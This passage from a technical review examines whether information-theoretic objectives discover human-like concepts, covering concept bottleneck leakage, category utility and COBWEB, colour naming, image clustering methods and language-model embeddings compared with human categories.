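α × Σ log P(label of item i | item i, all other labelled items) − number of contradictions

where the language model supplies the probabilities. The sum measures mutual predictability, meaning how well the model can infer each label from all the others. The search starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly labels another item, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises (or occasionally, early on, if it falls).

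Unlike mutual information, mutual predictability has no term that rewards variety, so giving every item the same label earns a high score by making each label perfectly predictable. The penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, prevents this.

Models fine-tuned on the discovered labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones at checking solutions to mathematics problems and on questions about common misconceptions. They outperformed models fine-tuned on crowd workers' labels at judging which of two answers is more helpful. The method also predicted a blog author's gender with about 80% accuracy, compared with an estimated 60% for people. In a larger test, a reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0% on a standard benchmark, and one trained on human labels scored 72.2%.

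Wen and colleagues also tested the search on a preference they invented, for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than chance at finding the preference, because nothing in the model's training made it stand out. The method also works poorly on long inputs, because the model has to process many labelled examples at once.

The two sets of results are consistent. Truth and helpfulness are prominent concepts for a language model processing answers to questions, so a search for coherent labels finds them. The same kind of search fails when another feature is more prominent or the intended one is obscure. The successes therefore give little assurance that the search will work for a new concept, especially one that people wouldn't think of themselves.

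Fifty labelled items are usually enough to detect this failure. A label unrelated to the intended concept will agree with it on about half of them, give or take 7 percentage points. Measuring agreement with uninteresting features, such as length, source and the last word, may then show what the search found instead. A designer can also add an irrelevant word to items at random, as Farquhar and colleagues did. If the discovered concept then matches the presence of that word, the earlier success was fragile.

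### Extra information in a named concept

The last failure can occur even when a concept is correct on every item. It is best known from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These models first predict concepts that people have named and labelled, such as "has a black wing", and then use only those concepts to predict a target, such as a bird's species. A user can read the predicted concepts to see why the model reached its answer, and can correct any predicted concepts that are wrong.

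The model usually passes on a number, not a yes or no. Suppose a model predicts cancellations from the concept "complaint". It outputs 0.90 for complaints from business customers and 0.99 for complaints from private customers. Both numbers mean "yes", so the concept is perfectly accurate, but the second stage can use the difference between them to infer the type of customer, which is called leakage. If a user changes the value to 0.99 to confirm a complaint, the model will also treat the customer as a private one.

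Conditional mutual information measures the problem. If Z is the number or vector that the model passes on, C is the true concept and N is some other property of the item, then

leakage = I(N; Z | C) = H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)

In the example, if the two types of customer are equally common among complaints, the leakage is 1 bit per complaint. A designer can estimate the leakage by training one classifier to predict N from C alone and another to predict N from C and Z, then comparing their losses.

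*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) used this measure, divided by H(N). One test was to tell animals from vehicles in small photographs. The concepts covered eight of the ten kinds of object, leaving out birds and aeroplanes. A model that used only the concepts couldn't tell birds from aeroplanes, because it would answer "no" to all eight for both. The standard model classified both confidently.

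Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training:

γ × D( p(z | x) ‖ q(z | c) )

q(z | c) is the distribution of Z expected from the true concept alone. The penalty pulls all items with the same concept value towards the same Z, which removes other information from Z. The table gives the leakage of task-relevant information as a percentage of H(N).

| | Animals and vehicles | Rendered objects (MPI3D) | Rendered objects (Shapes3D) | Faces | Birds |
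|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 33.5 | 35.0 | 45.5 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| Standard bottleneck | 34.7 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Weak penalty | 24.8 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Strong penalty | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

On three of the five datasets, the standard bottleneck leaked at least as much as a network trained without any concepts. The percentages in the first column understate the leakage because they cannot reach 100%. The eight concepts already settle most cases, so a model that separated birds from aeroplanes perfectly would score only about 43%. The standard model's 34.7% is therefore about four fifths of the maximum, and the model with the strong penalty still reaches about a quarter of it.

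The penalty lowered concept accuracy only slightly, from 96.5% to 95.8% on birds and from 92.2% to 91.8% on faces. Almudévar and colleagues expect accuracy on the main task to fall somewhat, because the leaked information helped with that task.

A measured leakage of zero can also be misleading. The classifier used to detect the extra information is an observer with limited data, in Pimentel and Cotterell's sense, so it may miss information that a more powerful second stage could use. Trying a larger classifier is a simple precaution.

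Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(X;C), all the information that the predicted concepts carry about the input. This is a blunter tool. When a model computes Z from X, the information splits into two parts:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X | C)

The first part is the concept and the second is the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the leakage. A penalty on the total also penalises representing the concept, so other terms in the objective have to compensate.

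On photographs of birds, a score for impurity within individual concepts fell from 4.69 to 2.01 for a standard model that passes numbers between its two stages and trains them together. For a model that passes only yes-or-no values and trains the stages separately, the score fell from 3.77 to 3.58, a change well within the variation between runs. The standard model's score for impurity spread across all the concepts fell only from 66.3 to 62.3, so much of that impurity seems to remain.

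Unlike Almudévar and colleagues, Galliamov and colleagues found that accuracy on the main task often improved. For the same standard model, it rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on birds and from 79.7% to about 85% on a dataset of everyday objects. But it is unclear whether compression was responsible, because in some cases the standard models carried less information about the input than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that standard models discard useful information while keeping some that is irrelevant. They also tried six strengths of the penalty and found no clear pattern, which is surprising if the penalty works as intended.

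For a user, the clearest sign of leakage is that correcting the model's concepts doesn't improve its accuracy. In Galliamov and colleagues' tests, replacing predicted concepts with the true ones steadily improved the penalised models' accuracy. The accuracy of the standard model that passes on numbers dipped partway through, when only some of the concepts had been replaced. Another good test is to leave out a concept that the task clearly needs and retrain the model. If accuracy hardly falls, the remaining concepts are probably carrying the missing information.

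## Do human categories maximise information?

A program that maximises an information objective has a fair chance of finding the categories people already use if those categories score highly on it. If they don't, a high score is no reason to expect people to recognise the concept. Psychologists have mostly tested whether human categories score highly by teaching people categories and timing how quickly they use them. Fewer experiments let people form their own categories, which is closer to what a program does with unlabelled data.

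### The level that people prefer

Someone who sees a picture of a kitchen chair will usually call it a chair, although "furniture" and "kitchen chair" are just as true. In 1976 Eleanor Rosch and colleagues named this preferred middle level the basic level. People recognise objects fastest at this level, and children learn its names first. Those names also tend to be short and common, which might partly explain the speed. Corter and Gluck point to experiments that rule this out as the whole explanation, because people who learned nonsense names for invented objects still did best at the middle level when its categories had distinctive features.

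Simple measures of a good category don't score middle-level categories such as "bird" highest. The chance that a winged thing belongs to a category never falls as the category gets broader, so this measure never scores "bird" above "animal". The chance that a member can fly is higher for robins than for birds, so this second measure tends to be highest for the narrowest category. Category utility balances the two tendencies.

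Corter and Gluck tested category utility on lists of features that people had written for fruit, musical instruments and furniture. The lists came from Tversky and Hemenway's *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (1984), and each hierarchy had one general category, three basic ones and six specific ones. Corter and Gluck also used drawings of invented tools from an experiment by Murphy and Smith (1982). The table gives the average category utility at each level.

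| | Specific ("cling peach") | Basic ("peach") | General ("fruit") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Musical instruments | 0.71 | 1.37 | 0 |
| Furniture | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Invented tools | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The basic level scores highest in every row, and in the natural hierarchies so does each of the nine basic categories individually. But the general category automatically scores zero when a collection contains nothing outside it. When Corter and Gluck added a contrasting group to each hierarchy, only five of the nine basic categories still scored highest, while "drum" and the three fruits scored below the general category. "Apple" and "peach" scored highest again when the contrasting group shared two features with fruit, but Corter and Gluck made that change after seeing the failure.

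The result also depends on averaging over categories. Six specific fruits at 0.69 each add up to 4.14, and three basic ones at 1.13 add up to 3.39, so the specific level has the higher total, as it does in every row. The categories people prefer therefore maximise, at most, the information per category, not the total.

Another weakness of the natural data is that people who list the features of apples already have the category "apple". In 1991 Gregory Murphy asked people to list the features of invented objects whose structure he knew. Each middle-level category added three features, but people listed almost six. At the other levels they correctly listed about one. Gosselin and Schyns (1997), in *Debunking the Basic Level*, cite this result as evidence that such lists are usable, but the result also suggests that the lists exaggerate the basic level.

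Experiments with invented objects avoid the problem. In Murphy and Smith's experiment, people took 678 milliseconds to confirm that a tool belonged to a middle-level category, 723 for a specific one and 879 for a general one. Category utility also ranks the middle level first, but it puts the general level slightly ahead of the specific one. Hoffmann and Ziessler (1983) arranged eight drawings into three different hierarchies, and people preferred the top level in one, the middle in another and the bottom in the third. Category utility correctly identified the middle and bottom levels, but tied the top with the middle in the first hierarchy. This is the best evidence for category utility, because the highest-scoring level mostly changed with the level people preferred.

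### Experts and shared features

Gosselin and Schyns then tested category utility on eight experiments with three levels each. It ranked 12 of the 24 levels correctly, while guessing would get about eight right. Jones's older measure and Gosselin and Schyns's new one each ranked 20 correctly.

Category utility matched human performance poorly where people found specific categories easy to use. Dog experts recognise a beagle as a beagle about as fast as they recognise it as a dog, and bird experts do the same with birds. To reproduce this, category utility would need at least 29 extra features for every specific category, because it averages a level's information over all the categories at that level. This averaging gives the basic level the highest score for novices, but it also makes the specific level score too low for experts.

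These comparisons also depend on how researchers describe the objects. Jones's measure wrongly ranked the general level highest when Corter and Gluck coded the invented tools, but correctly ranked the middle level highest when Gosselin and Schyns coded the same tools differently.

For *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance* (2000), Gosselin and Schyns designed new objects for which the theories make different predictions. Their model, SLIP, predicts speed from how many features a person has to check and how easy each check is. In one hierarchy, every specific category had its own shape, while every general category required a combination of two shapes that other categories shared. People took 948 milliseconds to confirm the specific category and 1,240 to confirm the general one. Category utility was 0.25 for the specific category and 0.33 for the general one, which predicts the reverse.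 Across seven conditions, category utility predicted the pattern correctly in four and SLIP in all seven.

SLIP's inventors designed these conditions around its two factors, and participants memorised the defining shapes beforehand, which probably made checking more important than it is in daily life. Still, the result shows that a category can be informative but slow to use. An information score measures what someone learns from knowing an item's category, not the work of identifying that category.

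### COBWEB

Corter and Gluck proposed category utility to explain which categories survive in a language, and warned against treating it as a theory of learning. Fisher turned it into a theory of learning with the program COBWEB. Trying every possible grouping is impractical for more than a few items, so COBWEB keeps a single tree of categories and adjusts it slightly as each item arrives.

Suppose it has seen two items with three yes/no features, 111 and 000, and has put each in its own class. The next item is 110. The table uses the logarithmic version of the score. Fisher's original score used squared probabilities and ranks these options the same way.

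| What COBWEB does with 110 | Information summed over features (bits) | Divided by the number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Puts it with 111 | 2.09 | 1.04 |
| Puts it with 000 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| Starts a new class | 2.75 | 0.92 |
| Merges everything into one class | 0 | 0 |

COBWEB puts 110 with 111, then repeats the choice inside that class. If it didn't divide the category utility score by the number of classes, it would start a new class for every new kind of item. To predict a missing feature, the program sorts the incomplete item down the tree and reads the answer from the class it reaches. *The Structure and Formation of Natural Categories* (Fisher and Langley, 1990) describes a test on the voting records of members of the US Congress. COBWEB predicted a member's party with about 89% accuracy, but a vote on immigration with only 55%, because that vote had little connection with the others.

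The program never reconsiders all the items together, so the order in which it sees them can change the tree. It can merge and split classes to repair early mistakes, though this doesn't always work. Fisher and Langley count some sensitivity to order in the model's favour, since people show it too.

COBWEB also offers an explanation for an odd result. Douglas Medin found that people had more difficulty with a pair of categories that a weighted sum of the features could separate than with a pair that it couldn't. In trees built with category utility, an item from the separable pair descends 1.87 levels on average before reaching a class containing only one of the two categories, compared with 1.37 for the other pair. The separable pair contained more items that resembled the wrong category, and the tree initially grouped these by resemblance.

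### The 2026 theory

In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan and colleagues propose that people learn categories that maximise mutual information with the features of what they experience.

The theory revises one that John Anderson published in 1991. Anderson asked how an ideal learner would group things if they came in distinct kinds and it could keep only one grouping in mind. In his rational model, the learner's goal is to predict unseen features accurately, and it puts each new item in the category most likely to have produced it. A "coupling" parameter controls how readily it creates new categories. MacLellan and colleagues replace prediction error with mutual information and Anderson's flat set of categories with a tree. Their learner also considers how each change affects the items it has already seen. The two learners' groupings differ mainly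 early on and become similar with plenty of data.

The model is a version of COBWEB that uses I(C;X) as its score. Each concept in the tree stores how often its items had each feature value, plus α imaginary observations of every value. If items can only be red or green, a concept whose only item is red gives the next item a 92% chance of being red when α is 0.1 and a 60% chance when α is 2. With a larger α, a concept therefore needs more items before its predictions move far from equal probabilities.

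To classify an item, the model treats the category label as a missing feature. It visits up to 100 concepts, starting with those that make the item most probable, and averages their predictions. The weight of each concept is its pointwise mutual information with the item:

log [p(x | c) / p(x)]

MacLellan and colleagues simulated three sets of classic experiments. In one, Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1977), people read descriptions of fictional individuals and learned which of two clubs each belonged to. They later classified the most typical member of each club best, even when they had never seen that member. Frequent repetition made items more recognisable but no easier to classify. The model reproduced these patterns, except that it rated one of the typical members as less familiar than people did. That may be because the published human data included people who had read about the typical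 members in advance.

Medin and Schaffer (1978) used shapes that varied in form, size, colour and position. In one experiment, they compared a shape that was close to the typical member of its category with one that was less typical but very similar to two examples of the category and to none outside it. People did better with the second shape. A model that simply adds up evidence from separate features can't predict this, but Medin and Schaffer's "context model", which compares each shape with remembered examples, predicts it. The new model's predictions were almost identical to the context model's.

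For Medin and Schaffer's other experiment, MacLellan and colleagues compared how well their model and Anderson's ranked the 12 shapes by people's confidence. The rank correlations were 0.95 for the new model and 0.91 for Anderson's. This advantage is very small, because with only 12 shapes, swapping two that are two places apart in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.03.

In Smith and Minda (1998), people learned to sort 14 nonsense words, including two exceptions that looked as if they belonged to the other category. People got the exceptions wrong at first, made no progress for a while, and then gradually learned them. The new model showed the same plateau and recovery. The hierarchical Dirichlet process, a rival model that generalises Anderson's, also learned the exceptions late but showed less of a plateau.

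These fits used an α of 1 for the clubs, 0.1 for the shapes and 2 for the words. MacLellan and colleagues tried several values and kept those that suited the data. The choice of α matters most for the words, because with any α below 0.6 the model gets the exceptions right from the start. The value of 0.1 that fits people's behaviour with the shapes therefore gives the wrong behaviour with the words. The context model has more adjustable parameters, so the comparison isn't unfair to the rivals, but a theory of how people learn should eventually explain why α changes.

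Fitting old data like these can show that a theory is workable and eliminate some competitors, as the results with shapes did for the model that adds up separate features. But it can't show that people maximise mutual information, because several theories with different objectives fit the same results nearly as well. The new model also changes both the objective and the tree, and MacLellan and colleagues haven't yet tested which change is responsible. They also haven't tested a prediction on which the theories disagree with new participants.

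A more basic limitation for concept discovery is that the experiments test how people learn categories they have been given, whereas a program searching unlabelled data has to decide which categories to form. In all three sets of experiments, someone else chose the categories and told people whether their answers were right. The model received the labels too, though the concepts in its tree don't need to match them.

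### How categories change perception

Feldman's *Mutual Information and Categorical Perception* (2021) measured how well people could distinguish unfamiliar shapes before and after learning to categorise them. The shapes varied along two dimensions, and Feldman tested pairs that differed in various directions within that space. The improvement in each direction was proportional to the mutual information between the feature that varied in that direction and the category. People would therefore improve twice as much at distinguishing shapes by a feature that carried 0.4 bits about the category as by one that carried 0.2.

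This is stronger support than a fitted curve because it relates a specific quantity to a change within the same people. However, it supports a narrower claim. Feldman set the categories and people's perception adjusted to them, so the result shows that people are sensitive to mutual information, as they would need to be to maximise it, but not that they choose categories to maximise it.

Other experiments partly support this. *Perceptual advantage for category-relevant perceptual dimensions* reports that learning often sharpens perception along the whole relevant dimension. Evidence for an extra gain at the category boundary is mixed, and it is stronger for faces and simple dimensions than for complex shapes. In speech, where the idea of a boundary effect is best known, *The myth of categorical perception* (2022) calls the effect an artifact of task demands. Dubova and Goldstone (2021), in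 *The Influences of Category Learning on Perceptual Reconstructions*, add that common experimental designs can't distinguish the proposed kinds of perceptual learning.

Category utility scores categories against a fixed list of features, which is too simple if categories do change perception. Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain*, argue from anatomy and brain recordings that categorisation happens throughout perception, rather than after features are detected. If so, the features people perceive depend partly on their categories, and a researcher's list of features can leave out what people have learned to see.

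### Colour words

Colour naming provides evidence about categories that nobody designed. Languages differ greatly in how many basic colour words they have and where they draw the boundaries between them. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) examines whether these naming systems are close to optimal under the information bottleneck.

In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind, slightly blurred, and says a word. The listener tries to reconstruct the colour. A good vocabulary minimises

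I(word; speaker's colour) − β I(word; colour to be reconstructed)

The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary and the second is its accuracy, so a larger β favours more and narrower words.

The data covered the naming of 330 colour chips in 110 languages of non-industrial societies and in English. The languages came close to the theoretical limit, and small changes in β explained much of the difference between them. Like real vocabularies, the theoretically optimal ones had soft boundaries and regions where naming was inconsistent.

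The result is impressive because the theory predicts where the boundaries fall as well as how many words there are. But much of the structure comes from the researchers' inputs. The distances between colours come from a standard model of human colour vision, and a program with a different measure of distance would find different categories. The researchers also had to estimate how often people need to communicate each colour, and they chose β separately for each language.

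*The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (Zaslavsky, Garvin and colleagues, 2022) later tested the theory over time in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana. Nafaanra had three main colour terms in 1978 and more forty years later, and its vocabulary was close to the limit both times. This is only one language, but the theory could have failed the test, so the result is more convincing than another fit to the original survey.

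How languages reach the limit is less clear. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024) simulated the process with neural networks. Networks that communicated about colours and taught their vocabulary to new learners developed systems that were efficient and similar to human ones. Networks that only communicated did so less clearly. Learnability may therefore shape human categories in a way that the bottleneck objective leaves out.

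### Where one event ends and another begins

People also divide time into categories. Listeners to a story can mark where one event ends and the next begins, and they agree reasonably well. One theory holds that people perceive a boundary when their predictions suddenly fail.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) compared Bayesian surprise with Shannon surprise in *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening*. They had people mark event boundaries in three stories and used the language model GPT-2 to predict each next word. Bayesian surprise measured how much each word changed the model's predictions about what would follow. Event boundaries coincided with brief rises in Bayesian surprise, but not in Shannon surprise.

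This makes sense, because a phrase such as "the next morning" is ordinary but changes much of what a listener expects. The study supports using Bayesian surprise to segment stories or recordings, but it doesn't show that surprise causes people to perceive a boundary. GPT-2's predictions are also only about words, whereas a listener presumably has expectations about the characters and their situation too.

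### Compressing similarity

Pothos and Chater (2002), in *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization*, propose that when people form their own categories, they choose the grouping that gives the shortest description of the similarities between the items. The theory uses no list of features and doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance.

Five objects have ten pairwise similarities, and there are 45 ways to compare one similarity with another ("is A more like B than C is like D?"). Each answer takes one bit, so a description without groups takes 45 bits. A grouping states that any two objects in the same group are more alike than any two in different groups. Suppose the objects form a group of two and a group of three, and this rule has no exceptions:

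- The groups contain four pairs, and six pairs run between them, so the rule settles 4 × 6 = 24 comparisons and leaves 21 to list individually, at a cost of 21 bits.
- There are 15 ways to divide five objects into two groups, so stating which one applies costs 3.9 bits.
- Stating that there are no exceptions costs 4.6 bits.

The total is 29.5 bits, a saving of about 15. If the grouping got three comparisons wrong, the program would also have to specify which ones, and the saving would fall to 4.5 bits. Putting all five objects in one group determines none of the comparisons, and neither does giving each object its own group. The theory therefore favours intermediate groupings without the division by number of classes that category utility needs.

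Pothos and Chater report that four experiments with meaningless items supported the theory's predictions. But the theory takes people's judgements of similarity as given and doesn't explain them, and those judgements may account for most of the results.

Pothos and Close note that people sorting items freely typically use a single dimension, such as size, and ignore the rest. Most information scores don't predict this. Category utility would favour it only if the other features varied with size or carried no useful information. People may choose one dimension because the rule is easy to remember and apply. For a designer, this suggests choosing the concept with the shorter rule when two concepts have similar scores.

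### Goals and causal theories

All of these theories work from features, similarities or predictions. In 1985 Murphy and Medin argued that people's theories about how the world works hold categories together instead. Young children know that a worm is alive, so they are more likely to expect a worm than a toy monkey to share an internal organ with a person, even though the monkey looks much more like a person. Artefacts raise a related problem, since corkscrews vary widely in shape, size and mechanism but belong together because they open bottles.

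Corter and Gluck reply that people also learn categories of meaningless objects, for which they have no theory, so statistics must play some part. They add that a theory may determine which features count before statistics determine the categories. This seems right, but it limits how much the statistics can explain. A program that receives only the shape, colour and weight of kitchen tools has no basis for grouping the corkscrews, whatever score it maximises. If it also receives "opens bottles" as one feature among fifty, category utility gives that feature the same weight as the colour of the handle.

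An information bottleneck can handle the corkscrews if someone chooses the tools' purpose as its target, which then stands in for the person's goal. Causal knowledge is harder to supply this way, because the child's theory of living things applies to properties that nobody has listed yet. Pothos and Chater suggest giving a shorter code to groupings that fit general knowledge, so that those groupings need less support from similarity. But they also call general knowledge "notoriously difficult to formalize", and they used meaningless items in their experiments partly to exclude it.

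## Do machine-learned concepts match human categories?

People's categories depend partly on goals and causal beliefs that a program's data may not contain, so only a direct comparison between the program's concepts and people's categories can show whether they match. Researchers use four kinds of test for this, and each can reject a good concept or accept a bad one.

### Ways to test a match

The most common test compares a program's groups with labels that people have given the items. To calculate accuracy, a researcher pairs each group with a different label so that as many items as possible match, then counts the matches.

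Suppose people have labelled 40 photographs "dog" and 40 "cat". One program puts all the cats in one group but splits the dogs into a group of 20 poodles and a group of 20 beagles. A second program makes one group of 30 dogs and 10 cats and another of 10 dogs and 30 cats. A third program puts every photograph in its own group.

| | Accuracy | Mutual information with labels (bits) | Normalised mutual information | H(label \| group) | H(group \| label) |
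|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, poodles, beagles | 75% | 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two mixed groups | 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One group per photograph | 2.5% | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 5.32 |

The first two programs have the same accuracy, although the first never confuses a dog with a cat. Only one of its breeds can be paired with "dog", so the 20 photographs of the other breed count as errors. Plain mutual information has the opposite fault. It gives the third program the maximum score, even though that program puts every photograph in its own group. Normalised mutual information, which divides by the geometric mean of the two entropies, ranks the first program well ahead of the others, though it lowers its score for separating the breeds. But it also ranks the third program above the second, whose two groups are mostly right. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects this by subtracting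 the agreement expected by chance, which gives the third program a score of zero.

The last two columns show the kind of mismatch. If H(label | group) is near zero and H(group | label) isn't, the groups are finer than the labels. If both are high, the groups cut across the labels. Anyone who can calculate mutual information can also calculate these conditional entropies, and they are worth reporting alongside any accuracy figure.

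Most benchmarks also fix the number of groups the program must make. A program that correctly divides dogs into two groups then has to merge two other labels, so it loses accuracy for both the split and the merge.

A second test correlates the similarities a program computes between items with human judgements, such as how alike two objects are or how typical a robin is of birds. This detects differences of degree that labels leave out. But average ratings hide differences between people, and a program can get a respectable correlation over everyday objects just by separating animals from tools.

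Researchers can also ask people to use the concept by naming it, spotting the item that doesn't belong or predicting how the program will sort a new item. People may do well on these tasks with a concept like "photographs that have a dark background", even if nobody sorts photographs that way. Success therefore shows that people can recognise the concept, but not that it is a human category.

The last test measures how often annotators agree with each other. This gives an upper limit for judging the other tests, because if two people agree on 70% of items, a program that agrees with one of them on 70% has done well. It is just as important to have a baseline, the score a trivial method would get. InfoCon's comparison with human-marked stages lacked one, and evenly spaced marks could have scored well on it. Annotators can also agree because the instructions were clear, even if they would not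 draw the distinction themselves.

### Image clusters and dataset labels

Ji, Vedaldi and Henriques (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, trained a network from scratch to sort photographs without labels. Their method, IIC, alters a copy of each photograph, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and maximises the mutual information between the classes the network assigns to the original and the copy. With ten classes, IIC only needs a ten-by-ten table of how often each pairing of classes occurs, so it can calculate the mutual information for a batch exactly, without a variational bound.

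On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, IIC's accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 52.2% for the next-best method and about 10% for guessing. The designers helped the network by choosing alterations that preserve the content of a picture and by setting the number of classes. The objective also favours classes of equal size, and the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common.

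Accuracy on the same collection has since reached 99.3%, a result that Baydar and Akbas (2025) report in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*. Their system, ICCE, also scores 89% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 70.4% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. It works in three stages:

1. Fifty small classifiers each learn to put an image in the same class as one of its near neighbours. Most of the training loss is a form of mutual information taken from an earlier system, TEMI.
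2. The program combines the 50 groupings into the one that shares the most normalised mutual information with all of them.
3. A final classifier learns to reproduce the combined grouping.

ICCE's objective is similar to IIC's, but it pairs each image with a neighbour instead of an altered copy. The biggest difference is that ICCE starts from the image representations of DINOv2, a large network already trained on 142 million images, and uses them to find the neighbours, rather than starting from pixels.

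TURTLE, which Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024) describe in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, also starts from pretrained features but doesn't maximise mutual information. It searches for a labelling that a simple linear classifier can reproduce with a wide margin, meaning that few items lie near a boundary. An entropy term stops it from putting everything in one class. With features from DINOv2 and CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, TURTLE reached 72.9% on ImageNet after less than five minutes of training. (Baydar and Akbas call ICCE the first fully unsupervised method to pass 70%. Perhaps they don't count a method that uses captions.)

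### How much the features supply

Much of this agreement seems to come from the pretrained features. Across 26 datasets, Gadetsky and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between TURTLE's accuracy and that of a linear classifier trained on the same features with all the labels. TURTLE finds the human classes when the features already separate them, and on five datasets it came within three percentage points of the linear classifier's accuracy.

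Comparing TURTLE with k-means shows how much TURTLE's search adds. *Hierarchical Textual Knowledge for Enhanced Image Clustering* (2026) reports the accuracy of both on 15 datasets, using CLIP features alone. TURTLE is typically about 5 percentage points more accurate, but k-means does better on two datasets, in one case by 38.9% to 25.6%.

CLIP was trained on captioned images, so its features reflect the words people use. DINOv2 was trained without captions, but its designers built the training set by retrieving images similar to those in curated datasets, including ImageNet. Human choices therefore influenced which kinds of object appeared in the data, and how often. IIC's 61.7% accuracy is a better measure of what a mutual information objective finds by itself.

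Features also explain some odd differences between datasets. In one comparison, TURTLE matched 99.7% of the labels on photographs of flowers but only 32.6% on photographs of cars, where a rival method given the class names matched 60.8%. Colour, body shape and camera angle are probably more prominent in the features than the make and model that car buyers care about. A designer who reports a match should therefore also report what k-means achieves on the same features, and include some human categories that captions seldom mention.

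How well learned concepts match human categories also depends on which labels are used. Baydar and Akbas test their method on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR20, which contains the same photographs with 20 broad labels instead of 100 narrow ones, so no single grouping can match both sets of labels perfectly.

The task in Ellis (2023), *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, is to guess the rule behind a few numbers. People who have seen only 16 rate 64 as about 50% likely to follow the same rule. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that the rule is "powers of two". In Ellis's system, a language model proposes up to 100 rules in English, and the system weights each rule by its prior probability and by how well it explains the numbers.

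With a prior from an ordinary language model, the system's predictions fit the average ratings of eight people fairly well. The fit became very close when Ellis tuned the prior on other human ratings. The fit was much worse when the system wrote its rules in Python instead of English, even with a tuned prior. The system therefore resembled people partly because its prior was tuned on human ratings and partly because English already has short phrases for the rules people find natural.

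### The Big Five

One match between machine-learned and human concepts comes from a personality test. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, ran their CorEx system on about ten thousand people's answers to 50 statements, such as "I am the life of the party". CorEx looks for hidden variables that explain as much of the total correlation among the answers as possible. It alternates between estimating each hidden variable for each person and moving each statement towards the variable it shares the most information with.

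CorEx found five groups of statements, which corresponded exactly to the five traits the test is meant to measure: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Ver Steeg and Galstyan did not specify the number of groups in advance. A group with a single statement has no correlation to explain, so splitting the statements too finely gains nothing. None of the other clustering methods they tried reproduced the five groups, even though those methods were given the number of groups.

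This result is impressive as a test of the algorithm, but it largely reflects how the questionnaire was designed. The designers wrote ten statements for each trait and intended each statement to measure only that trait. Several of the extraversion statements listed in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) are near-paraphrases, such as "I don't talk a lot" and "I have little to say", and two others mention parties. Answers to such similar statements would correlate whether or not extraversion is a real trait.

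More data from the same Big Five personality test can't settle whether learned concepts match human categories. *Bayesian Inference of Minimally Complex Models with Interactions of Arbitrary Order* (2020) analyses 1,013,558 respondents and finds that all but one of the interactions link questions about the same trait. It concludes that the test accurately measures five independent traits. Ver Steeg and Galstyan, however, point out that extraversion and agreeableness are correlated, and suggest that this is why a rival method that assumes independence came close but failed.

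Evidence from outside the questionnaire is more informative because it doesn't depend on statements written by a test designer. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to adjectives such as "energetic" and "bashful". The five largest components of those probabilities account for 74.3% of the variance, and each corresponds to one of the Big Five personality traits. But the model was presumably trained on a good deal of psychology, and the comparison used five components from the start.

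CorEx's results on DNA are better evidence that such an objective can find groupings nobody designed into the data. Given 4,170 genetic variables for 952 people, it learned one hidden variable that exactly separated Oceanians from everyone else, and others that nearly matched sex and several regions of origin. However, CorEx produced many variables, and the researchers labelled those that matched categories they already knew. The unlabelled variables may be equally real or may be noise.

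### *From Tokens to Thoughts*

Language models learn from human text, so we might expect their internal groupings to resemble human categories. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) test this in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using more than 40 models and three psychological studies from the 1970s.

In those studies, people rated how good an example each item was of a category the researchers named, such as a chair as an example of furniture. Together the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The ratings measure how typical people find the items, but not how they would group them on their own. Most of the categories, such as "furniture" and "clothing", are broader than the basic level.

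Shani and colleagues represent each item by its embedding in each model. They take one embedding from the input layer, where context plays no part, and others from every later layer after putting the word in the sentence "This is a ___." They then make three comparisons:

- For broad categories, k-means divides the embeddings into as many groups as there are human categories, and AMI measures the agreement.
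- For typicality, they correlate human ratings with the similarity between an item's embedding and its category's, such as "robin" and "bird".
- For compression, they give each grouping a score that combines its information cost with the spread of its members.

#### Broad categories and typicality

Every model's groups agreed with the human categories better than chance. Shani and colleagues report an average adjusted mutual information (AMI) of about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are much older and simpler word representations, did about as well as recent language models. In one model whose training history is public, AMI reached about 80% of its final value within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

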